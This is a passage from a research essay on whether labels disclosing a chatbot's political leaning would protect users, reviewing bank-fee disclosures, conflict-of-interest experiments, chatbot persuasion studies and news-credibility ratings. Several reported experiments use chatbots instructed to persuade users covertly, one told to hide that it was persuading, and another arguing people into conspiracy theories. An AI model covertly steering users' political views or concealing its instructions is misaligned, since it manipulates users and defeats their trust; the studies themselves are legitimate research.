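The fee limits saved customers $11.9 billion a year, about 200 times as much. Banks had been letting customers exceed their credit limit and then charging them for it. The act banned this charge unless the customer had agreed to it in advance, and capped most late fees at $25. Over-limit fees on consumer cards fell almost to zero. The researchers found no sign that banks raised interest rates to compensate, though they could not rule out an increase that recovered part of the lost fees.

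Customers hardly changed their behaviour in response to the fee limits. They paid late about as often as before, and many still went over their credit limits. They saved money because the bank could no longer charge them as much, so the fee limits helped people who never read their bills.

The comparison is a little unfair, because many customers who banked online would have seen the notice only if they opened a copy of their statement. But even if ten times as many people had responded, the notice would have saved at most $570 million, about a twentieth of what the fee limits saved.

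This is good evidence for Ben-Shahar and Schneider's advice to regulate the underlying problem directly, at least for fees. Congress could write "$25" into a law because a late fee is a sum of money that nearly every customer wants to be smaller, but political slant has no comparable unit of measurement.

The rule on over-limit fees may be a better model, because it set a default instead of a maximum. A similar law could forbid companies to put partisan instructions in a system prompt unless the user asks for them. Vought's memo already does something like this for federal agencies, since it makes an exception for partisan judgments that the user prompted. Such a law would protect people who don't read disclosures. But it wouldn't cover accidental slants, officials would have to decide which instructions are partisan, and companies could challenge it as a restriction on speech.

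### Seven letters to Mexican cardholders

Perhaps American customers overlooked the payoff notice because their bills were full of other figures. Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017), in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, tested messages that were much harder to miss. They studied 167,190 cards from the riskiest third of a large Mexican bank's customers. In February 2011, the bank sent one of seven letters to the holders of about 77,000 of these cards. The envelope looked like a monthly statement but contained only the letter, with the important numbers in roughly 50-point type.

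These customers had a lot to learn. They paid an average of 44% a year in interest, and in a survey before the trial only 3% claimed to know their exact rate. In the month after the letters went out, the researchers found these changes compared with customers who got no letter:

| Content of the letter | Average debt | Share of customers behind on payments |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's interest rate | No clear change | No clear change |
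| Months needed to clear the debt with minimum payments | No clear change | No clear change |
| Debt is above average for similar customers (two versions, one with advice) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Risk of default is high for similar customers | Down 1.3% | Down 1.5 points |
| Risk of default is low for similar customers | No clear change | Up 1.4 points |
| People are often overconfident about paying off debt | Down 0.7% | No clear change |

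The interest-rate letter most resembles a label with a political score. It had no measurable effect except among customers who also had a card at another bank, whose debt fell by about 3%. This suggests that people use price information more when they have an alternative.

The letter about repayment time should have corrected customers' underestimates. In a later survey, they guessed on average that they would need 13 months to clear their debt, while the bank's records showed 27. But the letter didn't reduce their debt, and among customers who regularly paid interest, it raised the share behind on payments by about one percentage point two months after the mailing. Seira and colleagues suggest that some of them were discouraged by how long repayment would take and stopped paying. A notice can therefore inform people more accurately and still lead them to a worse decision.

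The "low risk" letter may be the most relevant to chatbots. The bank added it to the trial to congratulate customers who compared well with similar people, but more of them then fell behind on their payments. A company whose model did well on a political test would gladly print "Treated 98% of matched requests evenly". Users who saw this might check the model's answers less often, including the few that were slanted.

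All of these effects disappeared within about two months. In another experiment, two other Mexican banks sent customers a table of rival cards with their interest rates and annual fees. Some customers got the table once and others got it every month for seven months, with about 30,000 customers in each group. Neither version had a detectable effect on debt or late payment.

That result counts against the idea that a common scale would solve the problem, because these customers could see their own bank's price next to its competitors'. Unlike Tsai's shoppers, however, they had already chosen a card and would have had to apply to another bank to leave. A chatbot user can usually open a rival's website and start typing, so the Mexican experiment may understate what a comparison of models could do.

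Seira and colleagues also point out that a small effect can be worthwhile when a message is cheap to send. The "high risk" letter cost the bank 2.5 pesos and raised its profit by 285 pesos per customer. A line of text in a chat window would cost even less, so a mandate could perhaps be worthwhile even with a very small benefit, as long as the label didn't also have the effect of the "low risk" letter.

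### A yearly summary or a text message

People received the payday envelope as they picked up the money, while the Mexican letters came by post at no particular time. *Message received?* (Hunt, Kelly and Garavito, 2015) provides a closer test of timing, using British banks. Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, compared several ways of telling customers about their accounts. Their main data came from 500,000 customers of one large bank.

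Banks had agreed to send every customer an annual summary of their account and its costs. Some customers received theirs earlier than others, so researchers could compare the two groups. The summaries had no effect on overdraft charges, account balances or whether customers switched banks.

Text alerts did better, with customers who signed up for them paying 6% less in charges for unarranged overdrafts (spending more than is in the account without the bank's prior agreement). The bank's mobile app cut these charges by 8%. Customers with both paid 24% less, well over the two separate effects combined. Hunt and colleagues' explanation is that customers received the information in the alert without any effort and could act on it quickly through the app.

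People who sign up for alerts may already be trying to manage their money better, so these figures could exaggerate the effect. *Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem with experiments in which major British banks enrolled customers automatically. Alerts that arrived just in time to avoid a charge reduced unarranged overdraft and unpaid item charges by 17% to 19%. Adding an earlier warning brought no statistically significant benefit. Before the experiments, customers could have avoided more than half of their overdrafts by using their existing savings or credit cards. The alerts achieved less than half of that potential saving.

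A system card is like the annual summary, because it describes the product in general and doesn't arrive when it would be useful. A label that appears with a political answer is closer to the overdraft text alert. But the alert has two advantages that the label would lack. The bank knows exactly when an account is about to run out of money, and the customer knows that paying money in will fix it.

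To warn users that a particular answer was slanted, an AI company would have to detect the slant, and if it could do that reliably, it could presumably correct the answer instead. It could more easily supply the missing remedy, for example by letting users click a button next to every political answer to get the strongest opposing case. Judging by the British results, the button might matter as much as the notice.

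### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

A chatbot gives information and advice rather than a product with a price, like a loan, so its closest parallel in finance is an adviser with a reason to steer the client. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied this situation with a jar of coins. One participant guessed how much money was in the jar and earned more for being more accurate. An adviser, who had a better look at the jar, suggested a value.

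The researchers paid some advisers more when the listener guessed accurately, so both participants wanted the same thing. They paid other advisers more when the listener guessed high, and only some of the listeners paired with these advisers learned about the incentive.

Cain and colleagues found that listeners who learned of an adviser's incentive generally didn't discount the biased advice as much as they should have. They also found that disclosure could make the advice itself worse. Advisers may feel that the warning excuses their bias, which is called moral licensing. They may also exaggerate strategically, giving a higher number because they expect the listener to discount it.

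In an invented example, the jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the listener takes off $1, so the guess is $23, which is $3 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28. The listener is more suspicious and takes off $3, but the guess is $25, which is $5 too high. Disclosure helps only if it increases the listener's discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

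The same researchers returned to the question in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In two studies, they examined why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing, and in a third they confirmed that disclosure backfires when listeners don't discount the advice enough. In a fourth, they found one remedy, which was to show listeners biased and unbiased advice at the same time.

Disclosure does not have to backfire. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah accept in *The Limits of Transparency* that it would probably work if advisers and clients were all perfectly rational and informed, because clients could then work out how the incentive had distorted the advice and correct for it. Cain and Banker report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that laboratory results conflict, with some experiments suggesting that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce the harm.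 They doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

Competition may also restrain advisers. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to think about their reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI companies also compete for users, but bad advice hurts an adviser's reputation only if clients find out it was bad, and users can easily miss a political slant.

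Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A later federal law barely changed the average payment from drug companies to doctors, and it led to higher payments to fewer doctors. The drop in prescriptions could mean that doctors had been prescribing too much, but since generic drugs fell as well, the law may also have discouraged some useful treatment.

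### Working out the correction

Part of the coin-jar result probably doesn't apply to a chatbot. A human adviser knows about the disclosure and can exaggerate to make up for it. A model's answer normally stays the same with or without a label beside it, unless the company changes the model or puts the label's text in the conversation. Day to day, then, the user of a labelled chatbot only has to judge how much to discount its answers.

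This makes disclosure more promising than it was in the laboratory. If the slant stays fixed, any discount in the right direction improves the user's estimate, provided it is less than twice the size of the slant. In the example, if the adviser kept suggesting $24, a listener who took off $3 would be misled less than one who took off $1.

Listeners would find it harder to correct for political bias, though. In the experiment, the incentive had an obvious direction, the answer was a sum of money, and the jar had a true value. Even so, people corrected too little. Don Moore illustrates the difficulty in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* with a doctor whose outside relationship might affect their advice. A patient who learns of the relationship may reasonably suspect that it influences the doctor, but can't tell how much.

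A chatbot user has the same difficulty with every answer, and a published average may not help. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model's answers are 1.5 points too far left on abortion and 0.5 points too far right on tax. An accurate label would give its average leaning as 0.5 points left. If a user corrects for this by shifting every answer 0.5 points to the right, the answers on abortion are still 1 point too far left, and those on tax are now 1 point too far right. The average size of the error is 1 point both before and after the correction. Aldahoul and colleagues found that real models do lean different ways on different subjects.

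Many political questions also have no correct answer. A borrower who learns that a loan will cost $270 knows that a smaller number would be better and will eventually see the money leave the account. Users disagree about which political leaning is better, and a person whose view of immigration has shifted slightly sees no comparable loss. A warning about politics therefore has to work without the agreed goal and visible loss that made the dollar envelope effective.

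Users would not need this arithmetic if they could compare biased advice directly with unbiased advice, but unbiased advice on a political question is hard to find. A chatbot could instead show the best case for each side next to its own answer, or a service that offers several models could show replies from two that lean in opposite directions. Neither reply would be neutral, but users would see where they disagree and could check those points first.

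## What happens when chatbot users are told of bias or intent

Researchers have now tested chatbot users directly, which gives better evidence of how they would respond to a notice about politics than studies of bank customers or people guessing at a jar of coins. In most of these experiments, people give their opinion on an issue before and after discussing it with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. The average change is the persuasion effect. Some participants first read a message about the chatbot. If the message protects them, their opinions should move less than those of participants who didn't read it.

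### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) came closest to testing a political-leaning label in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six economic claims that most academic economists reject, including the claims that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about one of the six claims. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

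Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random. The first was blank. The second was a general notice that AI companies try to reduce bias but don't fully succeed, with advice to treat the answers as helpful tools. The third was a light warning that ChatGPT's training data might tilt it towards the other party. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media and academic sources, while Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news and X.

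The fourth screen, a strong warning, added facts about Sam Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the claim, on a 0–4 scale | Reduction in persuasion |
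|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | |
| General notice | About the same | None detectable |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The margins of error are wide (9% to 35% for the light warning and 16% to 40% for the strong one), so it isn't clear that Altman's donations and photographs added anything. The strong warning also made complete changes of mind rarer. After seeing it, 22.1% of people dropped the claim entirely or switched to the opposing statement, compared with 34.4% after a blank screen.

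DiGiuseppe and Robison compared the transcripts and found that people who had seen the strong warning wrote and argued more. Afterwards, they were less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again and trusted chatbots in general slightly less.

The general notice resembles the boilerplate a company would probably write if a law let it choose the words. It changed the result by less than 0.03 points on the four-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two warnings that worked both named a direction of bias, and it was always against the reader.

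This limits what a legislature can learn from the experiment, because nobody in it learned that ChatGPT favoured their own party, whereas Democrats and Republicans would both see a public label. Suppose a left-leaning chatbot moves everyone's opinions 10 points to the left, and an accurate label cuts this by 28% for Republicans, to 7.2 points. If the label made Democrats trust the chatbot more because it favoured their party, and they moved 12.8 points, the average shift would still be 10. The two parties would end up 5.6 points further apart than without the label. Whether Democrats would respond that way is unknown, and should be tested before a disclosure law is written.

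The warnings were also long. The light version for Republicans was 96 words on its own screen, far more than would fit in a label under a chat box. Even so, when the researchers later asked participants which bias, if any, the study had mentioned, 20% to 24% got it wrong.

### A general warning that worked

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had more success with a general message. Their participants read a paragraph of fewer than 60 words explaining that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if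 the person was near the middle.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. That was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots had not moved people far to begin with. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

In the second experiment, some participants also read which side the chatbot had been instructed to argue for, but this made no significant difference. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit because its participants were split between three groups. Still, the result counts somewhat against the view that the direction of a leaning is the most useful thing to disclose.

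The wording probably helps explain why this general message worked when DiGiuseppe and Robison's did not. Their notice described AI systems as designed to give balanced responses and mentioned companies' efforts to reduce bias, which could easily have reassured readers. Orchinik and Rand's paragraph raised the possibility that somebody had told the chatbot to manipulate them. But the topics and models also differed, and no experiment has compared the two texts directly.

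Orchinik and Rand's result might appeal to a legislature because a general warning requires no official test of a chatbot's politics. But such a warning can't help anyone choose between chatbots. It also suited these participants unusually well because all of them were talking to chatbots instructed to change their minds, whereas most people who read the same warning at home would be using chatbots without such instructions.

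### "AI-generated" and "instructed to change your opinion"

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label that identifies a chatbot as AI with one that reveals what the chatbot is for. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50's duty to tell people they are talking to an AI took effect. Each of the 1,500 participants, all UK adults, discussed one of 60 policies with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for the policy using facts and evidence. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

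A third of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. Another third first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, then a banner above and below the chat throughout the conversation. For the rest, the card also showed the position the chatbot would argue for, the opening part of its actual instructions, and a statement that it had been told not to admit that it was persuading them. Their banner read in part "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Both cards stayed on screen for at least ten seconds.

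Opinions moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The AI label didn't reduce the shift, although 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. It gave participants no new information, since 98% or 99% of people in every group, including the one with no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that had not been there.

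This can't be the whole explanation, because AI labels have also failed to make messages less persuasive to people who didn't already know an AI had written them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-debated policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. Only 31% of those told nothing guessed that an AI had written it, so the label gave most readers new information, and 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

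In a study that Gallegos and colleagues ran in July 2024, messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The effect differed by about a tenth of a point between messages labeled as AI and those with no label. The word "expert" in the label may have offset any suspicion that "AI" aroused. Among older participants, messages labeled as AI were about 3 points less persuasive than those labeled as human.

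Earlier studies had suggested that labeling a message as AI-written makes people rate it lower. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. But people can rate an argument poorly and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed.

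Knowing that the other party is a machine may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that participants in Tormala and Lu's research were more open to the opposing side's message when they thought it came from an AI.

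These results fit the warning experiments. People who learned of a hostile bias or a persuasive purpose argued more and changed their opinions less, while people who learned only that they were dealing with an AI did neither. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group reported looking harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, though they were no angrier than anyone else. The researchers asked about these reactions after measuring opinion, so they can't prove that arguing back protected people from persuasion.

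The intent disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, according to the study's estimates. But the disclosure combined several facts, and the experiment can't separate their effects. One of those facts, that the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose, is rather damning and may have caused much of the reduction.

Few ordinary chatbots could truthfully carry a notice like this. It suits a chatbot that a campaign has set up to win votes, or a general one whose company has secretly written a partisan instruction into the system prompt. The FTC's draft statement addresses the second case. If a model's leaning came from its training data, there are no persuasive instructions to disclose. The nearest test of that case is DiGiuseppe and Robison's light warning, which blamed the training data and worked about half as well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a company could misreport its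 chatbot's purpose, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Noticing the bias without being told

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a claim that a supporter of free markets might make, that users can spot a slanted chatbot for themselves. The study had 299 American participants, half of them Republicans and half Democrats. Without being warned of any bias, each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral.

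In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to leave. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and asked the chatbot for advice. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

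Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased, and the rate was the same in both parties. Those who noticed moved about as far as those who didn't, whereas being told about a bias helped in the warning experiments. Timing may explain the difference. Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only at the end, and anyone who worked it out only then, perhaps because of the question, had already made their decision. Also, only about 100 people noticed, and Fisher and colleagues say the study may have been too small to detect a benefit.

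There was slightly more evidence that knowledge of AI helped. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their views less on the conservative topics, and two parts of the budget task showed weaker signs of the same pattern. Fisher and colleagues suggest educating users based on this, but the evidence is weak because people rated their own knowledge, it wasn't randomly assigned, and most of the comparisons showed no clear effect.

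The neutral chatbot unexpectedly moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on the subjects that liberals usually favour. A company could still have labelled it "neutral" in good faith, because it had scored as centrist on the Political Compass, mostly by declining to take sides.

### Discounting and correcting

Users can respond to a warning about a chatbot in two ways. One is discounting, which means giving everything the chatbot says less weight. The other is accurate correction, which means removing the slant and keeping the rest, and this is what a disclosure is supposed to achieve. A drop in persuasion is easy to measure, but it doesn't prove that a warning has worked, because discounting can also cause it.

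Suppose a user thinks a policy has a 40% chance of working, and a fair reading of the evidence would put it at 60%. An even-handed chatbot would move this user to 60%, and a slanted one to 80%. If a warning halved all persuasion, the user of the slanted chatbot would end up at the correct 60%, but the user of the even-handed chatbot would end up at 50%, which is less accurate than without the warning.

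DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were mostly in the second position. ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus and had been told to be truthful, so if the economists are right, the strong warning stopped about 12 in every 100 people from giving up a mistaken belief. Some of the six claims involve values as well as facts, and a person could reasonably resist being talked out of those. Still, a campaign group that judged the warning by how much it reduced persuasion would have counted it as a success.

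Republicans and Democrats read opposite claims about the same chatbot, and both groups listened to it less, which also suggests that people were discounting what it said. The effect therefore came from the claim, regardless of the model's real leaning, so a false label would presumably work as well as a true one.

The second feature involves people whose mistaken belief went against their own party's position. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then find it arguing against rent control. The warning gives that person a reason to take the argument seriously, because an argument against a left-wing policy is more convincing when it comes from a left-wing source. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warning's effect persisted when they accounted for whether a person's belief matched their party's position. Participants seem to have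 resisted whatever the chatbot argued once they were told it was biased against their side.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue people out of conspiracy theories, and told some of them beforehand that it would try to change their minds. The warning did not detectably weaken the effect. The only change that weakened it substantially was forbidding the AI to use facts and evidence. Perhaps people who know that an AI is trying to persuade them will still accept a good argument, as long as nobody has told them that it comes from a political opponent.

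That would be a very useful result, because it would mean that disclosing intent makes weak arguments less persuasive without weakening strong ones, but the study was too small to establish it. Only 132 people received the warning. The researchers had planned for groups of about 150 to reliably detect a treatment losing half its effect, so they could easily have missed a loss of 28%.

Without help, people are poor at telling the two kinds of argument apart. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and the people it had argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative than the others did and also reported greater trust in AI. A user's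 sense that a chatbot has been helpful is therefore a bad guide to how much to discount what it says.

When participants later received a specific correction, it did reverse the effect of the misleading conversation. This favours giving users the opposing case over giving them a general reason for doubt, although most political arguments, unlike conspiracy theories, have no factual answer.

To find out whether a label helps people correct accurately for slant, researchers would have to show the same label above slanted and even-handed answers and see whether people discount the slanted ones more. Orchinik and Rand list something like this as future work. Until such a test is done, the 23%, 28% and 48% reductions show only that warnings make people harder to persuade, which is good or bad depending on what the chatbot tells them.

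### How much persuasion there is to prevent

Ordinary chatbot use may persuade people very little, which would leave little persuasion for a warning to prevent. The best evidence is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other was unmodified, and some of its users had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

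Eight weeks of secret argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Those 21 points are the kind of effect a survey experiment typically captures. The participant has agreed to discuss a political issue and has to continue for several rounds, while the chatbot uses every reply to try to change their mind. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on this kind of enforced exposure. Outside a survey, people have to receive a message before they can accept it, and most people don't open a chatbot to hear arguments against their views on trade. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for the difference between receiving and accepting a message in their estimates in *A Framework to Assess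 the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

Much of the effect also fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that an AI's persuasive effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when participants were measured again months later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinion only once, right after the conversation, and found that disclosing intent prevented about 6 points of persuasion. If the same share faded in their experiment, the disclosure would be preventing less than 1 point a few months later.

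Survey experiments exaggerate the benefit of a warning for similar reasons. Participants see it once, just before the only conversation it applies to. A label in the chat window would stay there for months, and people would get used to it, as they do to security warnings. Suppose secret persuasion moves opinion by 1 point over eight weeks, and a warning halves that for anyone who notices it. The label would prevent half a point of average movement if everyone noticed it, but only a tenth of a point if one user in five still noticed it by the time politics came up.

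Small average effects can matter when a chatbot has many users. One percentage point of 100 million users is a million people, and a tenth of a point is 100,000. The field experiment may also understate the effect of a politically leaning model. It covered only one policy, which probably seldom came up in many people's conversations, whereas a leaning model may show its bias in every political answer, and some users ask many political questions.

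Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the enormous persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in real life. This apparent absence is weaker evidence than the field experiment, since private conversations leave few traces. But if Tadepalli is right, the case for a label would have to rest less on protecting people's opinions and more on their right to know.

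In one respect, forced exposure could make a warning look less effective than it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete two rounds of conversation before moving on, even after reading that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. At home, they could have closed the window. Anyone who did would also have avoided the remaining 6.3 points of persuasion, but the experiment could not count these people.

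## Whether users would switch models: news-source ratings and partisan choice

A user who learns that a chatbot leans left can argue with its political answers and still keep using it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their strong warning made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, but they did not check whether anyone stopped using ChatGPT. Burtell and Mahmood hope consumers will "vote with their feet", which would require some of them to switch to another model.

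No experiment appears to have followed users for weeks to see whether a political score makes them switch chatbots. The nearest parallel is news, where readers can also switch sources with a click and outside groups have rated the sources for years.

### Reliability ratings in the browser

NewsGuard is a company whose journalists score news websites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and labels its advertising. Its browser extension puts a shield next to links in search results and social media feeds, green for scores of 60 or more and red for lower scores. In 2020, CNN and Fox News both had green shields, while the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the left-wing Daily Kos had red ones.

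Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested the shields on Americans that summer in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022). They offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install the extension and compared that group with one that got no offer. They reported that 95% of the first group installed it and 80% still had it running in the final week. Of the 3,337 people who completed both surveys, 968 also let the researchers see which websites they visited.

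After three to four weeks, the shields had not measurably changed how much reliable or unreliable news people read. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary), so any average effect must have been very small. The shields also had no detectable effect on people's trust in the media or belief in false stories about Covid-19.

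Most participants had little room to improve. In the weeks before the experiment, more than 65% visited no unreliable sites, and the news they read had an average score of 87.6. They may also have seen few shields, since the typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

The tenth of participants who read the least reliable news did seem to respond. Their average reliability score rose by 5.4% while the extension was working, and was 8.6% above its starting level in the two weeks after NewsGuard began charging and the free shields lost their colours. A reader who started at 60 would have gone to about 63 and then 65. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these readers gradually learned which sites to avoid. However, they looked at this group only after the main tests had found nothing, and it contained about 100 people, so somebody should repeat the test before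 lawmakers rely on it.

A political label might likewise do little for people whose chatbot is already fairly balanced and more for users of the most slanted ones. But NewsGuard's users could raise the score of the news they read without switching to outlets with different politics. A conservative could get a green shield by replacing Gateway Pundit with Fox News, whereas a conservative who replaces a right-leaning chatbot with a neutral one gets answers that match their views less.

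Other browser extensions, such as Nobias and Media Bias/Fact Check, do rate news sites for ideological bias. Aslett and colleagues doubt that these would have had a larger effect than NewsGuard. No comparable field experiment seems to have tested them, so the best evidence about how political leaning affects choice comes from readers choosing between outlets whose politics they already know.

### Choosing by the logo

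Iyengar and Hahn (2009), in *Red Media, Blue Media*, showed American voters four current headlines at a time and asked which story they would like to read. For most participants, each headline carried the logo of Fox News, CNN, the BBC or the public radio network NPR. A computer assigned the logos at random, so the same story about Iraq might appear under Fox for one person and NPR for another. The other 251 of the 1,023 participants saw the headlines without logos, which showed how popular each story was by itself.

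Republicans preferred stories with the Fox logo and chose a given CNN or NPR story only about 10% of the time. Democrats avoided Fox about as strongly but had no clear favourite among the other three sources. The partisan split was widest for stories about politics, Iraq and race relations, but it also appeared for crime, sport and travel. The Fox logo nearly doubled the rate at which Republicans chose travel and sports stories.

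The travel result matters for chatbots because it suggests that a political reputation can influence choices unrelated to politics. But the participants were only clicking on a headline in a survey, and they gave up nothing by choosing one over another. Readers also learn more from a logo than they would from a rating, since they know the outlet's presenters and style and have years of experience with it.

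The BBC's logo attracted conservatives less than liberals to stories on politics, race relations and travel, although Iyengar and Hahn had expected both groups to be equally indifferent to a foreign broadcaster with a reputation for independence. A chatbot that a tester scored as neutral might likewise attract one party's supporters less if they distrusted the tester.

People seem to value neutrality when they judge what to believe. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), human participants rated politically centrist headlines as the most credible and headlines aligned with the other side as the least. But a reader may trust a balanced source most and still choose to read one they enjoy agreeing with.

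### Two kinds of switching

A label could lead users to more neutral models, or it could help them sort themselves into models that share their politics.

Suppose 50 liberals and 50 conservatives all use a model that scores −20, on a scale where negative numbers mean left-leaning. A law then requires labels, and users learn from them that rival models score −40, 0 and +40. They might all move to the model at 0, or the liberals might move to the one at −40 and the conservatives to the one at +40.

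| | Before labels | Everyone picks the neutral model | Users sort by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the models in use | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average distance from 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Gap between liberals' and conservatives' models | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The average score improves by the same amount in both cases, so a regulator who tracked only that number would report success even if the two parties had moved 80 points apart. Market shares alone could also mislead, because they don't show the politics of the users who switched. To tell the outcomes apart, a researcher needs to know each user's politics and which model they used before and after the label appeared.

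An experiment could test whether labels make users switch chatbots by offering people several, including a neutral one, showing the labels to a random half of participants, and recording which chatbots everyone uses over the following months. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the answers, some participants could see different labels on the same chatbot, as Iyengar and Hahn's participants saw different logos on the same headline.

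Even this might not show what users intended. Iyengar and Hahn cite research in which partisans on both sides tended to see mainstream news as biased against them. A conservative who picks a right-leaning chatbot may believe it is the neutral one. An official score could bring that person closer to the centre, but only if they trusted it more than their own impression.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could choose between fact-checking chatbots with different politics, and 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning bot while 64.2% of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. Most participants could tell which way the bots leaned. They seem to have favored bots that shared their politics, although more than a third of conservatives did not choose a right-leaning one.

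Moderates' choices are harder to explain, since 75.4% of them chose the left-leaning bot. They may have expected it to check facts better, or it may have seemed closer to what they were used to. The study apparently offered no neutral bot, so it can't show how many people in any group would have preferred one. Choosing a bot for a single task is also easier than giving up a familiar product.

### Which party uses which chatbot

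There is little sign so far that Americans choose chatbots along party lines. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots in February 2026. Democrats use AI somewhat more at work, with 27.8% using it at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. But Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that this gap disappears once they account for education, industry and occupation.

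Fewer figures are available for individual brands. The market-research firm EMI Research Solutions found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the chatbots ranked in the same order in every political group. Its respondents used ChatGPT more than Pew's did and were probably more interested in technology than the general public, so the comparison between parties is more useful than the percentages themselves.

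This result is strange if people choose a chatbot by the slant of its answers. In the 2025 survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, the public judged OpenAI's models the most left-leaning. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans who had read no warning were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Yet Republicans seem to use it at least as much as Democrats do. Perhaps they seldom ask it about politics, or they notice the slant and tolerate it.

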